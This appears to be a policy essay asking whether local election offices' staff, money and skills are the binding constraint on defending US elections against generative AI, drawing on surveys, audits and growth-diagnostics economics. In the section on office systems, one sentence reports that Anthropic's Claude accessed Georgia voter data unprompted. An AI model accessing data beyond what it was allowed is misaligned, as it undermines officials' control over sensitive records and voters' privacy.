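# Is Local Capacity the Binding Constraint on Defending Elections Against Generative AI?

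## Who runs elections and what generative AI can do to them

Local governments run most elections in the United States. The local election office, which may belong to a county, city or town, registers voters, runs polling places and counts ballots. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request, gives people cheaper ways to disrupt that work. How well elections hold up depends in part on local capacity, which is the staff, money, technical skill and time an office can use. Some people think local capacity limits the defence of elections more than anything else does. Others would look first to AI companies and the law, to public trust and the conduct of political leaders, or to shared services, meaning security help that a state, a federal agency or a common body gives to many offices at once.

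### States, counties and towns

The Constitution leaves the times, places and manner of congressional elections to state legislatures, subject to any rules Congress makes. The legislatures write the election law, and in most states the counties carry it out. The National Association of Counties' *2026 Intergovernmental Roundtable* (2026) lists 36 states where counties alone run elections and six, including Michigan and Wisconsin, where counties and municipalities share the work. In Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont, cities and towns alone run elections. In Alaska and Delaware, the state runs them. The list leaves out Connecticut and Rhode Island, which have no county governments.

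State election offices, by contrast, issue procedures, approve voting systems, certify results, train local officials and pass on grant money. They also keep the statewide voter registration database required by the Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA). Local administration varies more. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Helping America Vote* (2025), a single official, usually a county clerk or auditor, runs local elections in 26 states and a board runs them in eight. In the other 16, two or more offices share the work. Alabama, for example, divides it among the sheriff, the probate judge, the clerk of the circuit court and a board of registrars.

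The federal role is small and mostly advisory. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) distributes federal election grants (HAVA grants) and issues guidance, but it has no power to regulate elections. The President fired its commissioners in 2026, according to Verified Voting's *Election Security News*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has advised election offices on security since 2018. The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a network that passes threat warnings to election offices, lost its federal funding in 2025. The effect of a federal measure also depends partly on the state and local systems that carry it out, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The State and Local Role in Election Administration* (2019).

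Published counts of local jurisdictions disagree. The EAC's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025) puts the number above 10,000, while the handbook the EAC prepared with the National Conference of State Legislatures gives "more than 8,000". Nancy Tate, a former director of the League of Women Voters, writing for ICMA, an association of city and county managers, gives 10,000 jurisdictions and more than 8,000 local officials, which would be consistent if some officials cover more than one jurisdiction. The smallest jurisdictions have fewer than 100 registered voters according to the handbook and a few hundred according to the EAC's web page. The largest, Los Angeles County, has more than 5.8 million according to the handbook. Three quarters of local officials together serve 8% of the country's voters, and 8% of officials serve three quarters of them.

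A weakness confined to the small offices would therefore affect most election officials but fewer than one voter in ten. It could still do harm, because a delayed result or a confusing video from one township can feed a national argument. In *How secure are the 2026 midterms?* (Castro, 2026), the political scientist Daniel Schatz said that thousands of separate administrations make a single point of failure much harder to exploit. Therese Pearce Laanela, of the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, agreed that this arrangement adds resilience but said that poorer communities may struggle to recruit experts.

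### An election year in a large office and a small one

Months before an election, staff update the voter rolls, determine which contests go on each voter's ballot, proof the ballots and send them to the printer. They book polling places and recruit and train temporary workers to staff them. About 770,000 people did this work nationally in 2024, according to the EAC's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025). Staff also test every machine, almost always in public. They then mail ballots, starting with those for soldiers and citizens overseas, and in many places early voting opens while the office is still preparing for Election Day.

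The work after the polls close is less familiar. Paige Mellerio of the National Association of Counties explains that election-night totals are unofficial, and that during the canvass the office still has to check the identity of provisional voters, let voters correct signature problems where state law allows, reconcile the figures and send the state an official result. Audits and any recount have their own deadlines. Primaries and special elections can repeat the whole cycle several times a year.

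Every office has this list, whatever its size. The EAC, in *Strengthening the Election Workforce*, compared a one-person office in a small town with a county department of hundreds and found the same essential tasks in both. Tate compares an office of 60 staff with one that has a single part-time worker. A large county, though, has specialists in election technology, logistics and law, and can call on other county staff for communications and policing. The National Association of Counties notes that in a rural county, one employee may look after both the elections and the county's computers.

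The smallest election offices can have very few staff. In Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, the clerk, Kyle Rowe, handles budgets, vendor payments, tax disputes and public records requests, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (Newsroom America, 2026). In a big county, a suspicious email goes to a technician, a reporter's call to a press officer and a demand for documents to a lawyer. In an office like Panton's, all three go to one person, who may also be proofing ballots that week.

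### Five kinds of threat

In *Risk in Focus*, its guidance for the 2024 elections, CISA judged that generative AI would probably amplify existing risks without introducing new ones. A Department of Homeland Security official quoted in GovExec's *AI is creating 'more sophisticated' but not unprecedented election threats* (2024) similarly said that the tactics were familiar and that AI made them faster and more personal. That assessment still describes most of the problem. It is least accurate for intrusion into computer systems, because AI agents can now carry out long sequences of steps without a person directing each one.

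The threats fall into five kinds, according to what they hit:

1. Office systems and staff: tailored phishing, cloned voices of officials, automated intrusion.
2. Voters' knowledge of how to vote: false closure notices, fake office websites, wrong chatbot answers.
3. Belief in the count: fabricated footage of fraud.
4. Office time: records requests or voter challenges that people draft by machine and send in bulk.
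5. Voters' choice of candidate: covert or misleading persuasion.

Attackers who go after **office systems and staff** mostly target the systems that counties use all year, such as registration databases, electronic poll books, websites and email, and seldom the voting machines. The usual way in is phishing, a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Writing a convincing one used to take research, because the sender had to know details such as the name of the ballot printer, the state office's house style and the date of the next deadline. A language model can collect these details from public pages and write a different message for every clerk in a state. Attackers had already found such details effective. *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024), a threat report for election offices, records campaigns that used election-themed lures and stolen election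 correspondence. Voice cloning can make phone calls convincing too, since recordings of public meetings can supply enough speech to imitate a clerk asking a deputy for a login.

Automated intrusion reduces the skilled labour needed to find a weak point and write code to exploit it. AI systems can also access election data with no attacker involved. Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia voter data unprompted and that officials saw no foul play.

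Most of the defence here falls to the election office or the county technicians who support it. The Center for Internet Security, in its *Election Security Spotlight*, recommends strong passwords, a second login step and staff training that includes test phishing messages. This advice is not new; the Brennan Center observed in *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) that experts had for more than a decade urged election offices to adopt the necessary practices. AI mainly makes the consequences of delaying them worse.

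Some weaknesses, however, are outside a county's control. Gibson (2026) reported in *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* that the Princeton researcher Max Springer used public voter records and about $20 of AI credits to reconstruct the order in which people had cast nearly all in-person ballots in the Georgia counties he studied. With one more public record he could match voters to their ballots, and he did so for 2,200 votes in two counties. The cause was a flaw in the vote-counting software that researchers had exposed in 2022. The vendor released a patch the next year, but Georgia's secretary of state's office said it had made no significant software updates since 2019. The counties received guidance on handling the problem but not the patch.

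Generative AI threatens **voters' knowledge of how to vote** by making local detail easy to produce. A false notice that a polling place has moved works better if it names the right street and school gymnasium and carries the county's logo, and someone abroad can now produce such notices for hundreds of counties in several languages. Copying an election office's website takes little more effort. Voters can also get wrong information without anyone intending to mislead them. *Should you ask AI about voting?* (ABC News, 2026) reported that by July 2026 officials were grappling with voters who asked chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude about upcoming election dates.

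The office has one great advantage against this second kind of threat because it holds the correct answer. It can publish polling places early, keep its website running through an attempt to flood it with traffic, and answer the telephone. It can also put out a correction within the hour if somebody is free to write one, but Tate notes that most offices have no public affairs staff. States can take on some of this work. Idaho, for example, runs one election site, VoteIdaho.gov, for voters in all 44 counties. Only the AI companies can change what a chatbot answers, and it is up to web hosts, platforms and telephone carriers to remove a fake page or block a wave of calls.

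An attack on **belief in the count** requires no access to an election. A deepfake, which is realistic AI-made audio, image or video of something that did not happen, can show a worker tearing up ballots in a named county, which once would have required a set, props and an actor. The election office can answer with evidence such as custody logs, the numbers on tamper-evident seals, security video and statements from observers from both parties. Tate advises starting long before Election Day, so that the public already knows what normal procedure looks like. Much of this work falls to people who are counting votes at the time. But candidates, news organisations and platforms largely decide how many people hear the office's evidence, so an office with excellent records may still fail to convince the public.

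Demands on **office time** get less attention than deepfakes, but they shift work most plainly from sender to receiver. Public records laws require an office to answer requests for documents, often by a deadline. In 2022, before AI drafting was common, a town clerk in western Massachusetts told Vermont Public about hostile requests, sent to many election offices at once, for records that did not exist or were not public (*Western Massachusetts town clerk says local officials overwhelmed by predatory records requests*). Each needed an answer within ten days, and at times they interfered with the clerk's other duties. According to *FOIA-Flooded Elections*, a law review article, records requests take up hundreds of hours of election officials' time, at the expense of preparing for elections.

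Anybody can now use a chatbot to write a public records request in legal language, vary it and send it to every clerk in the state. Answering one takes as long as it ever did, because staff still review most records by hand, according to GovExec's *How public records requests could help 'fight AI with AI'* (2026). The article proposes that agencies use AI for the review, which might help those that can afford the software keep up with requests.

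AI's share of the growth in requests is uncertain. The best figure in the Newsroom America summary comes from David Cuillier of the University of Florida, who concluded that AI had helped write at least 29% of the requests the federal Department of Education received in July, up from almost none before 2025. The department is not an election office, and local evidence rests more on officials' impressions. Chautauqua County, New York, blamed AI when it sought $105,982 for another paralegal, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). Most of the volume may not be hostile. Two companies that sell leads to government contractors each send about 180,000 requests a year. The motive makes little difference to the hours Rowe loses in Panton.

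Voter challenges, in which a private person disputes somebody's registration, work similarly. Software can compare lists and produce names in bulk, and staff must check every one. Some may belong to living voters whom the software has marked as dead, an error found in tests that Groves (2026) reported in *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms*. The election office does nearly all the defensive work here. Help would have to come from legislators, who set the deadlines and can limit repeat requests, or from a state office that supplies model answers.

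The last kind, aimed at **voters' choice of candidate**, includes influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shape what a public believes or does. In 2024 CISA and other federal agencies jointly warned that generative AI had made convincing foreign influence material much easier and cheaper to produce and spread. Local election offices play almost no part in defending against these operations, because they must serve all voters evenly and so cannot rebut claims about candidates. Extra staff would not change that. Platforms, AI companies, campaigns, journalists and federal investigators have the tools to respond.

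### Paper ballots and audits

Paper ballots are a safeguard that works even if a phishing message has succeeded and a false video has spread widely. Once a voter has marked a paper ballot, or checked one printed by a machine, it is a record that no software can alter. Scanners count the ballots, but officials keep them for 22 months after a federal election and can recount them. Engineers call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result, and paper is the usual way to achieve this.

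Paper records help only if somebody checks them. In a post-election audit, officials compare a sample of the paper records with the machine totals, whether or not the race was close. A traditional audit typically checks a fixed share of precincts or machines. A risk-limiting audit samples more ballots when the margin of victory is narrower, and continues until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, if necessary to a full hand count. Outsiders must be able to see that the sample is random. *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026) shows Pennsylvania officials rolling ten-sided dice to make the 20-digit number that counties use to select their batches.

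Paper records and post-election audits now cover nearly the whole country. In *United in Security* (2026), the Bipartisan Policy Center expected 96% of voters in 2026 to use a ballot with a paper trail they could check. It expected 69% of voters to mark the ballot by hand and 27% to use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints the choices. MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* lists audits in all 50 states. Traditional audits are mandatory in 36 states and risk-limiting audits in seven. Nebraska conducts audits without a legal requirement.

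Georgia's review of its May 2026 primary covered about 2.08 million ballots. Enhanced Voting's *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2026) attributes 74 differences on hand-marked ballots to reviewers' readings of what the voter meant and 69 to a failure to re-export records after more scanning. The reviewers worked from scanned images, which is a weaker test than checking the paper ballots, but the differences they found are very unlike the vote switching alleged in fraud stories.

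Paper records and audits do not protect every vote. Louisiana still uses paperless machines statewide on Election Day, and these machines leave no independent record for officials to check the votes against. Gibson cites studies that found people often miss mistakes on a ballot-marking device's printout, and an audit would then confirm the wrong choice. Audits also cannot recover the vote of someone who stayed home after reading a false notice that their polling place was closed.

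The safeguard also depends on the offices it protects, because paper ballots are good evidence only if staff can account for where they have been since voters cast them. In North Carolina, the 100 county boards audit alongside the state board after every election (North Carolina State Board of Elections, *Post-Election Audit Report for the March 3, 2026 Primary Election*, 2026). Across the country, Mellerio writes, counties pay for audits with some support from the state.

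## What it means for one constraint to be binding

An office like the one in Panton is short of staff, money, specialist skills and time. Those shortages matter to the defence of elections only to the extent that relieving them would improve it. A town could double its clerk's hours and still fail to correct a fabricated video because residents no longer believed what the town told them. Local capacity is the binding constraint if loosening it would improve the defence of elections more, for a given cost, than loosening any other constraint.

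### From optimisation to development economics

The term comes from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best result within a set of limits. In *Lesson 52* (2025), a set of mathematics course notes, a constraint is binding if the best solution uses up everything the constraint allows. Suppose an election office has 300 staff hours and ten rooms for testing machines, and its best plan takes all 300 hours but only six rooms. Only the hours are binding. The shadow price of a resource is the gain in the outcome from one more unit of it, so here it is positive for hours and zero for rooms. A shadow price can be negative when an input is fixed at too high a level, according to *The Shadow Value*, an economics textbook section, as it would be for a county that has to store and maintain more machines than it uses.

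Development economists took up the idea after many poor countries had adopted a standard package of market reforms, known as the Washington Consensus, with very uneven results. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that governments have limited political capital and waste it on long lists of reforms. They picture an economy as a set of activities, some of them distorted by a tax or a market failure. A distortion opens a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people engaged in it. If u is welfare and τⱼ is the size of distortion j, then:

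du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ × ∂(sᵢ − pᵢ)/∂τⱼ

Here sᵢ and pᵢ are the social and private values of activity i. The multiplier λⱼ is a shadow price, the welfare gained from a small cut in distortion j, leaving aside its effects on other activities. The sum captures those effects, which can raise or lower welfare. Suppose tariffs protect both a finished product and a part that goes into it. Cutting the tariff on the part raises welfare directly, but it also makes the overprotected product even more profitable, and the country could end up worse off.

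Any single item on a long list of reforms may therefore backfire, and nobody can work out all the interactions in advance. Starting with the largest distortion is no safer. Removing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing, for example, will do little if firms see nothing worth investing in. Hausmann and colleagues recommend easing the constraint with the largest λ, because side effects are less likely to cancel a large direct gain.

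Both warnings apply to elections. The widest gap between what an office has and what security guidance recommends may not be the gap most worth closing. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, software that finds more online rumours makes more work for the clerk who has to answer them.

A shortage can be visible without being the binding constraint. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, compares Ghana, Mexico and Thailand, which all expanded schooling after 1970. Thailand made the least progress in schooling, yet its income per head boomed while Ghana's stagnated. Santos and Hani argue that a constraint cannot be judged in isolation, since skills bind only when they are scarcer than the other things an economy needs. In the same way, even strong evidence that election offices are understaffed cannot show that local capacity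 is the binding constraint without evidence about AI companies, public trust and shared services.

Identifying the binding constraint also requires considering what it takes to loosen each limit, because the multiplier λ measures only the gain from doing so. In elections, the requirements differ in kind. A county can hire another technician with money, but a law on deepfakes takes legislators' time and carries political risk, and public trust can't be bought at a known price. The binding constraint may also depend on who is acting. A county board can hire staff but cannot change how a platform ranks a video. Congress has more options, so its binding constraint could be different.

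### Scarcest inputs and substitutes

In some systems, the scarcest input alone determines output. A mailed ballot needs a ballot paper and an envelope, so extra envelopes do nothing for an office that has run out of ballot papers. Usually only one shortage matters at a time, and spending on anything else is wasted until that shortage is fixed.

Other inputs can partly replace each other. An office without a technician can hire a vendor, borrow someone from the county or lean on the state. Easing any of several constraints then helps, and "binding" can only mean the constraint where easing it brings the highest gain per dollar. Development practitioners seem to find this the usual situation. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US foreign aid agency that diagnoses constraints before it invests, typically finds two or three binding ones in a country, according to its *Constraints Analysis*.

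### An illustrative example: the polling place that has not moved

The numbers here are illustrative and come from no study. On the day before an election, a false notice with the county's logo announces that a polling place has moved. A correction works only if someone notices the fake (probability 0.9), the office answers within the hour (0.5), media and platforms carry the answer (0.8) and voters believe it (0.7). Each figure is the chance of that step once the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance that the whole chain works is their product:

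0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.25

| Starting point | Chance at the start | Office step raised to 0.9 | Belief raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.32 (belief at 0.9) |
| Belief at 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.22 (belief at 0.6) |

Where most voters trust the county, the priority is to fix the slow office. The comparison favors the office a little because it raises the office's step by 0.4 and belief by only 0.2. But raising the office's step by 0.2 would still bring the chain to 0.35, more than the same increase in belief would. Because the steps are multiplied together, the gain per point from improving one step equals the product of the others, which is largest for the weakest step.

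Where few voters trust the county, helping the same office with the same staff answer faster is no longer the best first step. It raises the chance that a correction works only from 0.07 to 0.13, because most people who see the correction dismiss it.

Differences in cost can overturn both results. When belief is 0.7, improving the office gains 2.8 times as much as improving belief, so improving belief is the better buy only if it costs less than about 36% as much. When belief is 0.2, improving belief gains 2.5 times as much, but improving the office is still the better buy if it costs less than 40% as much. It could easily be that much cheaper, because a county can train a second person within weeks to approve and post corrections, while it is hard to name a programme that reliably trebles trust in a county government.

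The result also depends on how the steps in the chain combine. If only the weakest step counted, the starting chance would be 0.5, and a better office would raise it to 0.7, where belief becomes the limit. Raising belief first would leave the chance at 0.5.

A second route to the voter can also make extra local capacity less valuable, even if nothing in the local office changes. Suppose a state service independently gives 60% of voters the right address. The chance that a voter gets it by at least one route is then 1 − (0.75 × 0.40), or 0.70. A better local office would raise that to 0.78, a gain of 0.08, compared with 0.20 without the state service.

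### Four tests

Nobody can read a shadow price directly off an economy, so economists look for symptoms. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, a guide they called a "mindbook", proposed four tests, which MCC puts as questions. Each has a version for elections:

1. Is the price or cost of the missing factor high? For elections: does extra local capacity pay off?
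2. Do changes in its availability tend to move investment or growth? For elections: do changes in capacity move the outcome?
3. Do people and firms take on significant costs or risks to get round the shortage? For elections: do offices?
4. Do those who rely heavily on the factor fail to thrive? For elections: do the places that depend least on local capacity do best?

The Growth Lab, summarising the method it uses in its field projects, says a binding constraint is usually in short supply and therefore high in price. Price is a poor guide in election work because counties set pay by budget, so a shortage of technicians tends to appear as an unfilled post rather than a high salary. Economists have the same problem when governments subsidise electricity or cap interest rates, and they estimate a shadow price instead. Chautauqua County wanted $105,982 to pay for a paralegal, but the value of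 that help depends on what staff would do with the hours it freed.

MCC adds that a factor binds only where supply is low and demand is strong. Banks in a country may lend little because they have no money or because few firms want to borrow. Similarly, a county may publish few corrections because it has no press officer or because it has had few rumours to correct.

The second test needs a change in capacity, and American elections have had several, including the HAVA grants and the federal cuts of 2025 and 2026. But attackers' tools improved over the same years, and money often arrives after trouble has started, so a county that reports more incidents after receiving a grant has not necessarily wasted it.

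Workarounds are easier to observe. A clerk may borrow the county's technician, pay a vendor, pool staff with the next town or put records requests through an unvetted AI tool. These are evidence of a binding constraint to the extent that they burden the office or expose it to risk, so using a free state service counts for less. The test can miss the worst cases, since an office with one part-time worker may not have time to arrange a workaround.

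A well-known example of the fourth test comes from an essay by Hausmann, which Hahn quotes in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Camels thrive in the Sahara and hippopotamuses are scarce there, which suggests that water limits animal life. A Vermont town where the clerk runs everything is like the hippopotamus because it relies more on local capacity than a county in Delaware, where the state runs elections. If local capacity binds, Delaware should withstand AI-enabled attacks better than Vermont. But attackers do not choose targets at random. They have more reason to attack a large county in a close presidential state than a Vermont town or a Delaware county, and an office that nobody has attacked looks the same as one with excellent defences. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness.

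Asking officials what holds them back may not be a good substitute for the tests. Rodrik, in Hahn's account, warned that asking successful firms about their main problems could mislead, because the firms that survive are the "camels" that have learned to live with the worst shortage. Hahn doubted this, reasoning that a camel in a desert would still worry about water, and suggested that the limits on existing firms might differ from the limits that stop new ones from appearing. Both possibilities apply to surveys of election officials. Sitting officials can best describe their own workload, but surveys of them leave out people who resigned or never applied.

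Claims that money is the binding constraint need particular care. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, report that after more than a decade of these diagnoses a shortage of finance is often hard to disprove. MCC counted finance as binding in only two of 30 country programmes, and governance in 20. Money buys staff, software and training, so almost any weakness in an election office can be described as a lack of money. A grant would nearly always help, so its usefulness is little evidence that money is the limit that matters most.

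The Growth Lab's method also includes explaining why the constraint exists and why nobody has removed it. If a county board could afford a second clerk but has declined for ten years to hire one, the shortage is real but the cause may be political. In that case, a one-off grant would relieve the office only until the money ran out.

Another difficulty is that there is no agreed measure of how resilient elections are, whereas economists who study growth have agreed on income per head.

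### What to measure

An election is resilient if, even under attack, eligible people can vote, officials count the votes correctly and the public has good reason to accept the result. These outcomes are separate and have no common unit. A county might protect its registration database perfectly and still fail to convince the public that a video is fake.

Success is also hard to see, because it consists largely of harm that did not happen. There is no record of voters who would have stayed home without a quick correction. Serious attacks are rare in any one county, and federal general elections come only every two years, so chance plays a large part in any local record. Better offices may even look worse, because an office with a trained technician detects phishing that its neighbour misses and so reports more incidents.

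That leaves proxies, each of which covers part of the problem:

| Proxy | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a false notice to a published correction | How quickly the office responds | Offices can time only the rumours they notice |
| Clicks on test phishing messages; use of a second login step | How exposed office systems are | Offices that run tests are probably the more careful ones |
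| Website or registration outages near deadlines | Whether services keep running | Ordinary faults cause outages too |
| Votes with a paper record; differences found in audits | Whether officials can prove the count | Neither covers people who never voted |
| Provisional ballots; voters arriving at the wrong place | Whether voters had correct information | State rules differ, and people who stayed home leave no trace |
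| Days taken to answer records requests | Pressure on office time | Legal deadlines and the difficulty of requests vary |
| Surveys of confidence in the local count | Public belief | Confidence tends to rise among supporters of the winner |

Staff numbers and budgets do not belong in the table because they measure capacity, the suspected cause. An index of resilience that included them would make local capacity look decisive whatever happened on Election Day. Hours of training have the same defect, as schooling did in Ghana, because they measure an input. The share of staff who still click on a test phishing message comes closer to measuring what the training was meant to achieve.

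## The case that local election offices are the weakest point

People who see local capacity as the binding constraint point to a mismatch between attacker and defender. Someone with a language model can write to every clerk in a state in an afternoon, and each clerk then has to deal with the result alone. *The ASD AI Election Security Handbook* (Gorman and Levine, 2024) makes this case for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund think tank. It describes how the job of election officials has grown. They were always administrators and logisticians, but after the 2000 election they also had to be communicators and legal analysts, and after 2016 cybersecurity experts. In 2020 people looked to them for public health guidance as well. By 2024, Gorman and Levine wrote, the job also seemed to call for AI expertise, and new duties often came with little or no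 new money.

### Cheap attacks and the office that has to answer

Gorman and Levine imagine an adversary emailing local offices in the name of the state election office, without the language errors that used to give foreign phishing away. They compare a wave of machine-written records requests to a denial-of-service attack that would overwhelm staff instead of a website.

On this view, the defence is harder to centralise than the attack because voters want answers from their local office. In States United's May poll of 1,537 adults, *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections* (2026), 65% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the local officials who administer elections, compared with 56% for governors and 54% for secretaries of state. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop in 2026 that most people were best served by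 going directly to election offices, even with chatbots available.

According to a grant report from the MIT Election Data and Science Lab (2024), voters who got their information "close to home", from local election officials and local news, had more confidence in elections, even if they had voted for Trump in 2020. The finding is a correlation, and people who already trust elections may be more inclined to get information from local officials.

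The local office's authority also has limits. Survey research by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found that voters are more likely to consult local offices about when, where and how to vote, but more likely to use search engines or news media for results (reported in Jackson, Weil and Adler, *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration*, 2024). The argument that local offices are the weakest point is therefore strongest for a false notice about a polling place and weaker for a fabricated video of fraud.

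### Small offices and stretched ones

The best description of these offices comes from an annual survey by the Elections & Voting Information Center, an academic research group. *Today's Election Administration Landscape* (Gronke, Manson and colleagues, 2025) draws on 659 replies from a sample of 3,105 local officials, surveyed shortly before the 2024 election. In the smallest jurisdictions, officials spend about four hours a week on elections in quiet periods and most of their time on property records and titles. Their election work rises to about 20 hours a week during an election period and reaches roughly nine times its usual level at the peak. Officials in large offices work about 60 hours a week at the peak, and in some offices the peak lasts eight to twelve weeks.

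Small and medium election offices struggle to pay full-time staff enough to attract people from other fields. Melissa Kono, the part-time clerk of Burnside, Wisconsin, a town of 500 people, earns her living as a professor. Votebeat's *Job satisfaction among election administrators continues to sink, survey shows* puts her pay as clerk at $6,000 a year. One official told the survey team that their office could not match the pay at In-N-Out Burger. Heider Garcia, who runs elections for more than 1.4 million voters in Dallas County, Texas, can pay his full-time staff enough to attract people from other fields.

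Local election officials earned an average of $50,000, compared with a median of $70,000 for comparable public executives, according to a January 2020 study cited by the U.S. Election Assistance Commission. Part of the explanation is how governments classify the work. Personnel systems often treat election officials as administrative support staff, according to *The HR of Democracy*, by a University of Maryland team (McLaughlin and Handy, 2026). Raising their pay can require a formal study that takes six months to a year. These studies usually compare salaries with those in nearby counties, which may have the same problem.

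McLaughlin and Handy's team visited offices in 30 jurisdictions across 17 states during the 2024 election and interviewed officials in ten more. They chose the places to show a range of sizes and structures, so their findings do not provide national percentages. Officials said they lacked people skilled in areas such as crisis management, data analysis and election software. The team also found that organisation charts leave out much of the workforce. In Mercer County, Pennsylvania, which has about 70,000 registered voters, the election office relies at busy times on temporary workers, employees of other county offices and volunteers from the political parties.

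Borrowing staff from other departments can be a sign of a binding constraint, and it has drawbacks. The lending department's own work may suffer, and the election office has to train and supervise the temporary staff each time. In very small jurisdictions, some other public services stop until the election is over.

Turnover among local election officials is also high, at 40.9% in 2024 according to the EAC. Parks (2025), in *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*, reported that the trend was especially strong in large jurisdictions. Issue One, a political reform group, found that 211 of 414 western counties had lost at least one chief election official between November 2020 and November 2025.

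The Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover*, which covers 18,644 officials, finds that turnover rose steadily over two decades, with only a slight uptick after 2020. Hostility since the 2020 election therefore cannot be the whole cause. New chiefs are also seldom novices. Jackson and colleagues put their average experience of running elections at eight years, or 11 in large jurisdictions.

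Offices without their own IT staff can lack even basic protections. In 2024 only 31% of election office websites used a .gov address, which makes an official site easier to tell from an imitation. Jackson and colleagues explain that some offices have no dedicated IT staff to manage the change, some share control of their website with the county, and some face costs such as repainting vehicles that display the old address. More staff would help the first group, but the second may instead need the county's agreement.

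The smallest offices seem to have less trouble with false information than larger ones. Votebeat reports that about 20% of officials in jurisdictions with fewer than 5,000 voters called misinformation a serious problem, compared with nearly half in those with more than 100,000. Kono says she can deal individually with any Burnside voter who has a problem or a doubt. Her counterpart in a county of 60,000 can't do that and probably has no press officer.

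In an analysis of its 2024 survey, the Elections & Voting Information Center found that 86% of officials said they had enough money to run a safe and accessible election, but only 25% agreed that they had enough time and resources to educate voters as well. Officials serving between 5,000 and 100,000 registered voters were the least likely to agree. They have too many voters to answer every call and email, and too little money for dedicated communications staff. This is perhaps the best survey evidence for the capacity argument, because it measures the capacity to educate voters separately from the capacity to run an election. It also suggests that the weakest offices may be in growing suburban counties rather than villages.

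### What officials told the Brennan Center

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, surveys local officials every year. For its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), researchers emailed 8,760 officials between January 27 and February 26, and 834 replied. They weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size and reported a margin of error of three percentage points.

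Eighty percent said their annual budgets would have to grow over the next five years to keep up with administration and security needs. Seventy-five percent had received no additional resources from state or local government to address the federal cuts to election security. Sixty-three percent were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, and 74% had the same concern about false information online. More than one in five had had a budget request turned down.

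The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025) drew 858 replies from 8,491 invitations, and the 2024 survey drew 735 replies. The figures on AI have moved furthest:

| Share of local officials who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| use AI in their work | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| want government guidance on using AI | 31% | 40% | 46% |
| are satisfied with federal support | 52% | about half | 45% |

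The share who needed bigger budgets rose from 75% to 80% between 2025 and 2026. With a margin of three points on each survey, chance alone could produce a gap of about four, so the increase is probably real but small. The doubling in AI use is well outside that range.

Offices use AI for modest tasks. The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) lists drafting social media posts and press releases and creating graphics as the most common. An office without a press officer struggles to do these jobs, so the tools could be most useful where staff are fewest. Nineteen percent of officials said that companies selling AI products had approached them, up from 15% a year earlier. The same share said they did not want government guidance on AI, and about a third had no firm view.

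Lack of money only partly explains why election offices have been slow to adopt AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises a meeting of researchers held just before the 2026 midterms. Lia Merivaki of Washington State University presented survey data showing that officials worried most about whether AI produces accurate election content and whether such content would damage public trust. These worries don't hold back an attacker who can tolerate occasional errors. Linzer described a wide communication gap between AI companies and election officials, and said that even offices with access to the tools may not have the skills or time to use them well.

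### The tabletop exercises of 2024

Officials had a chance to rehearse before the 2024 election. In December 2023, Arizona held tabletop exercises on AI, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) is a planning guide that draws on those exercises. The Bipartisan Policy Center then ran five exercises between April and July 2024, in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio. Participants included state and local officials, technology companies, nonprofit groups and the National Guard.

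The participants divided into four teams. One represented election officials, and another represented groups such as journalists and technology companies. A "blue sky" team planned as if resources were unlimited, and a team of "disruptors" invented new problems and introduced them halfway through.

Officials handled some scenarios easily. They dismissed a fake phone call from the secretary of state announcing new rules for provisional ballots, because states do not change policy by phone call and officials could check with colleagues in a group chat. For a flood of machine-written complaints, they suggested using a special inbox, replying in batches and requiring senders to pass a CAPTCHA. In every scenario, the election result could still be determined.

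Time was the difficulty in several others. If a fake website appeared just before voting, an office with no contact at the technology company might not reach the right person before the damage was done. One participant had needed to send Facebook an ID five times to verify an official account. If a rumour claimed that hackers had broken into a voting-machine vendor, officials could not prove it false. To reassure people, they might have to run the ballots again on a clean copy of the software and then audit them by hand, and the rumour could spread in the meantime. Some participants said that when a small office received more complaints than it could handle, staff would put their other work first.

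Small offices also had trouble with languages other than English. They often relied on Google Translate, and one participant's plan for responding to false information in Spanish was to go straight to the priest at the local Hispanic Catholic church. That may well be a good plan, but it depends on someone having time to make the visit.

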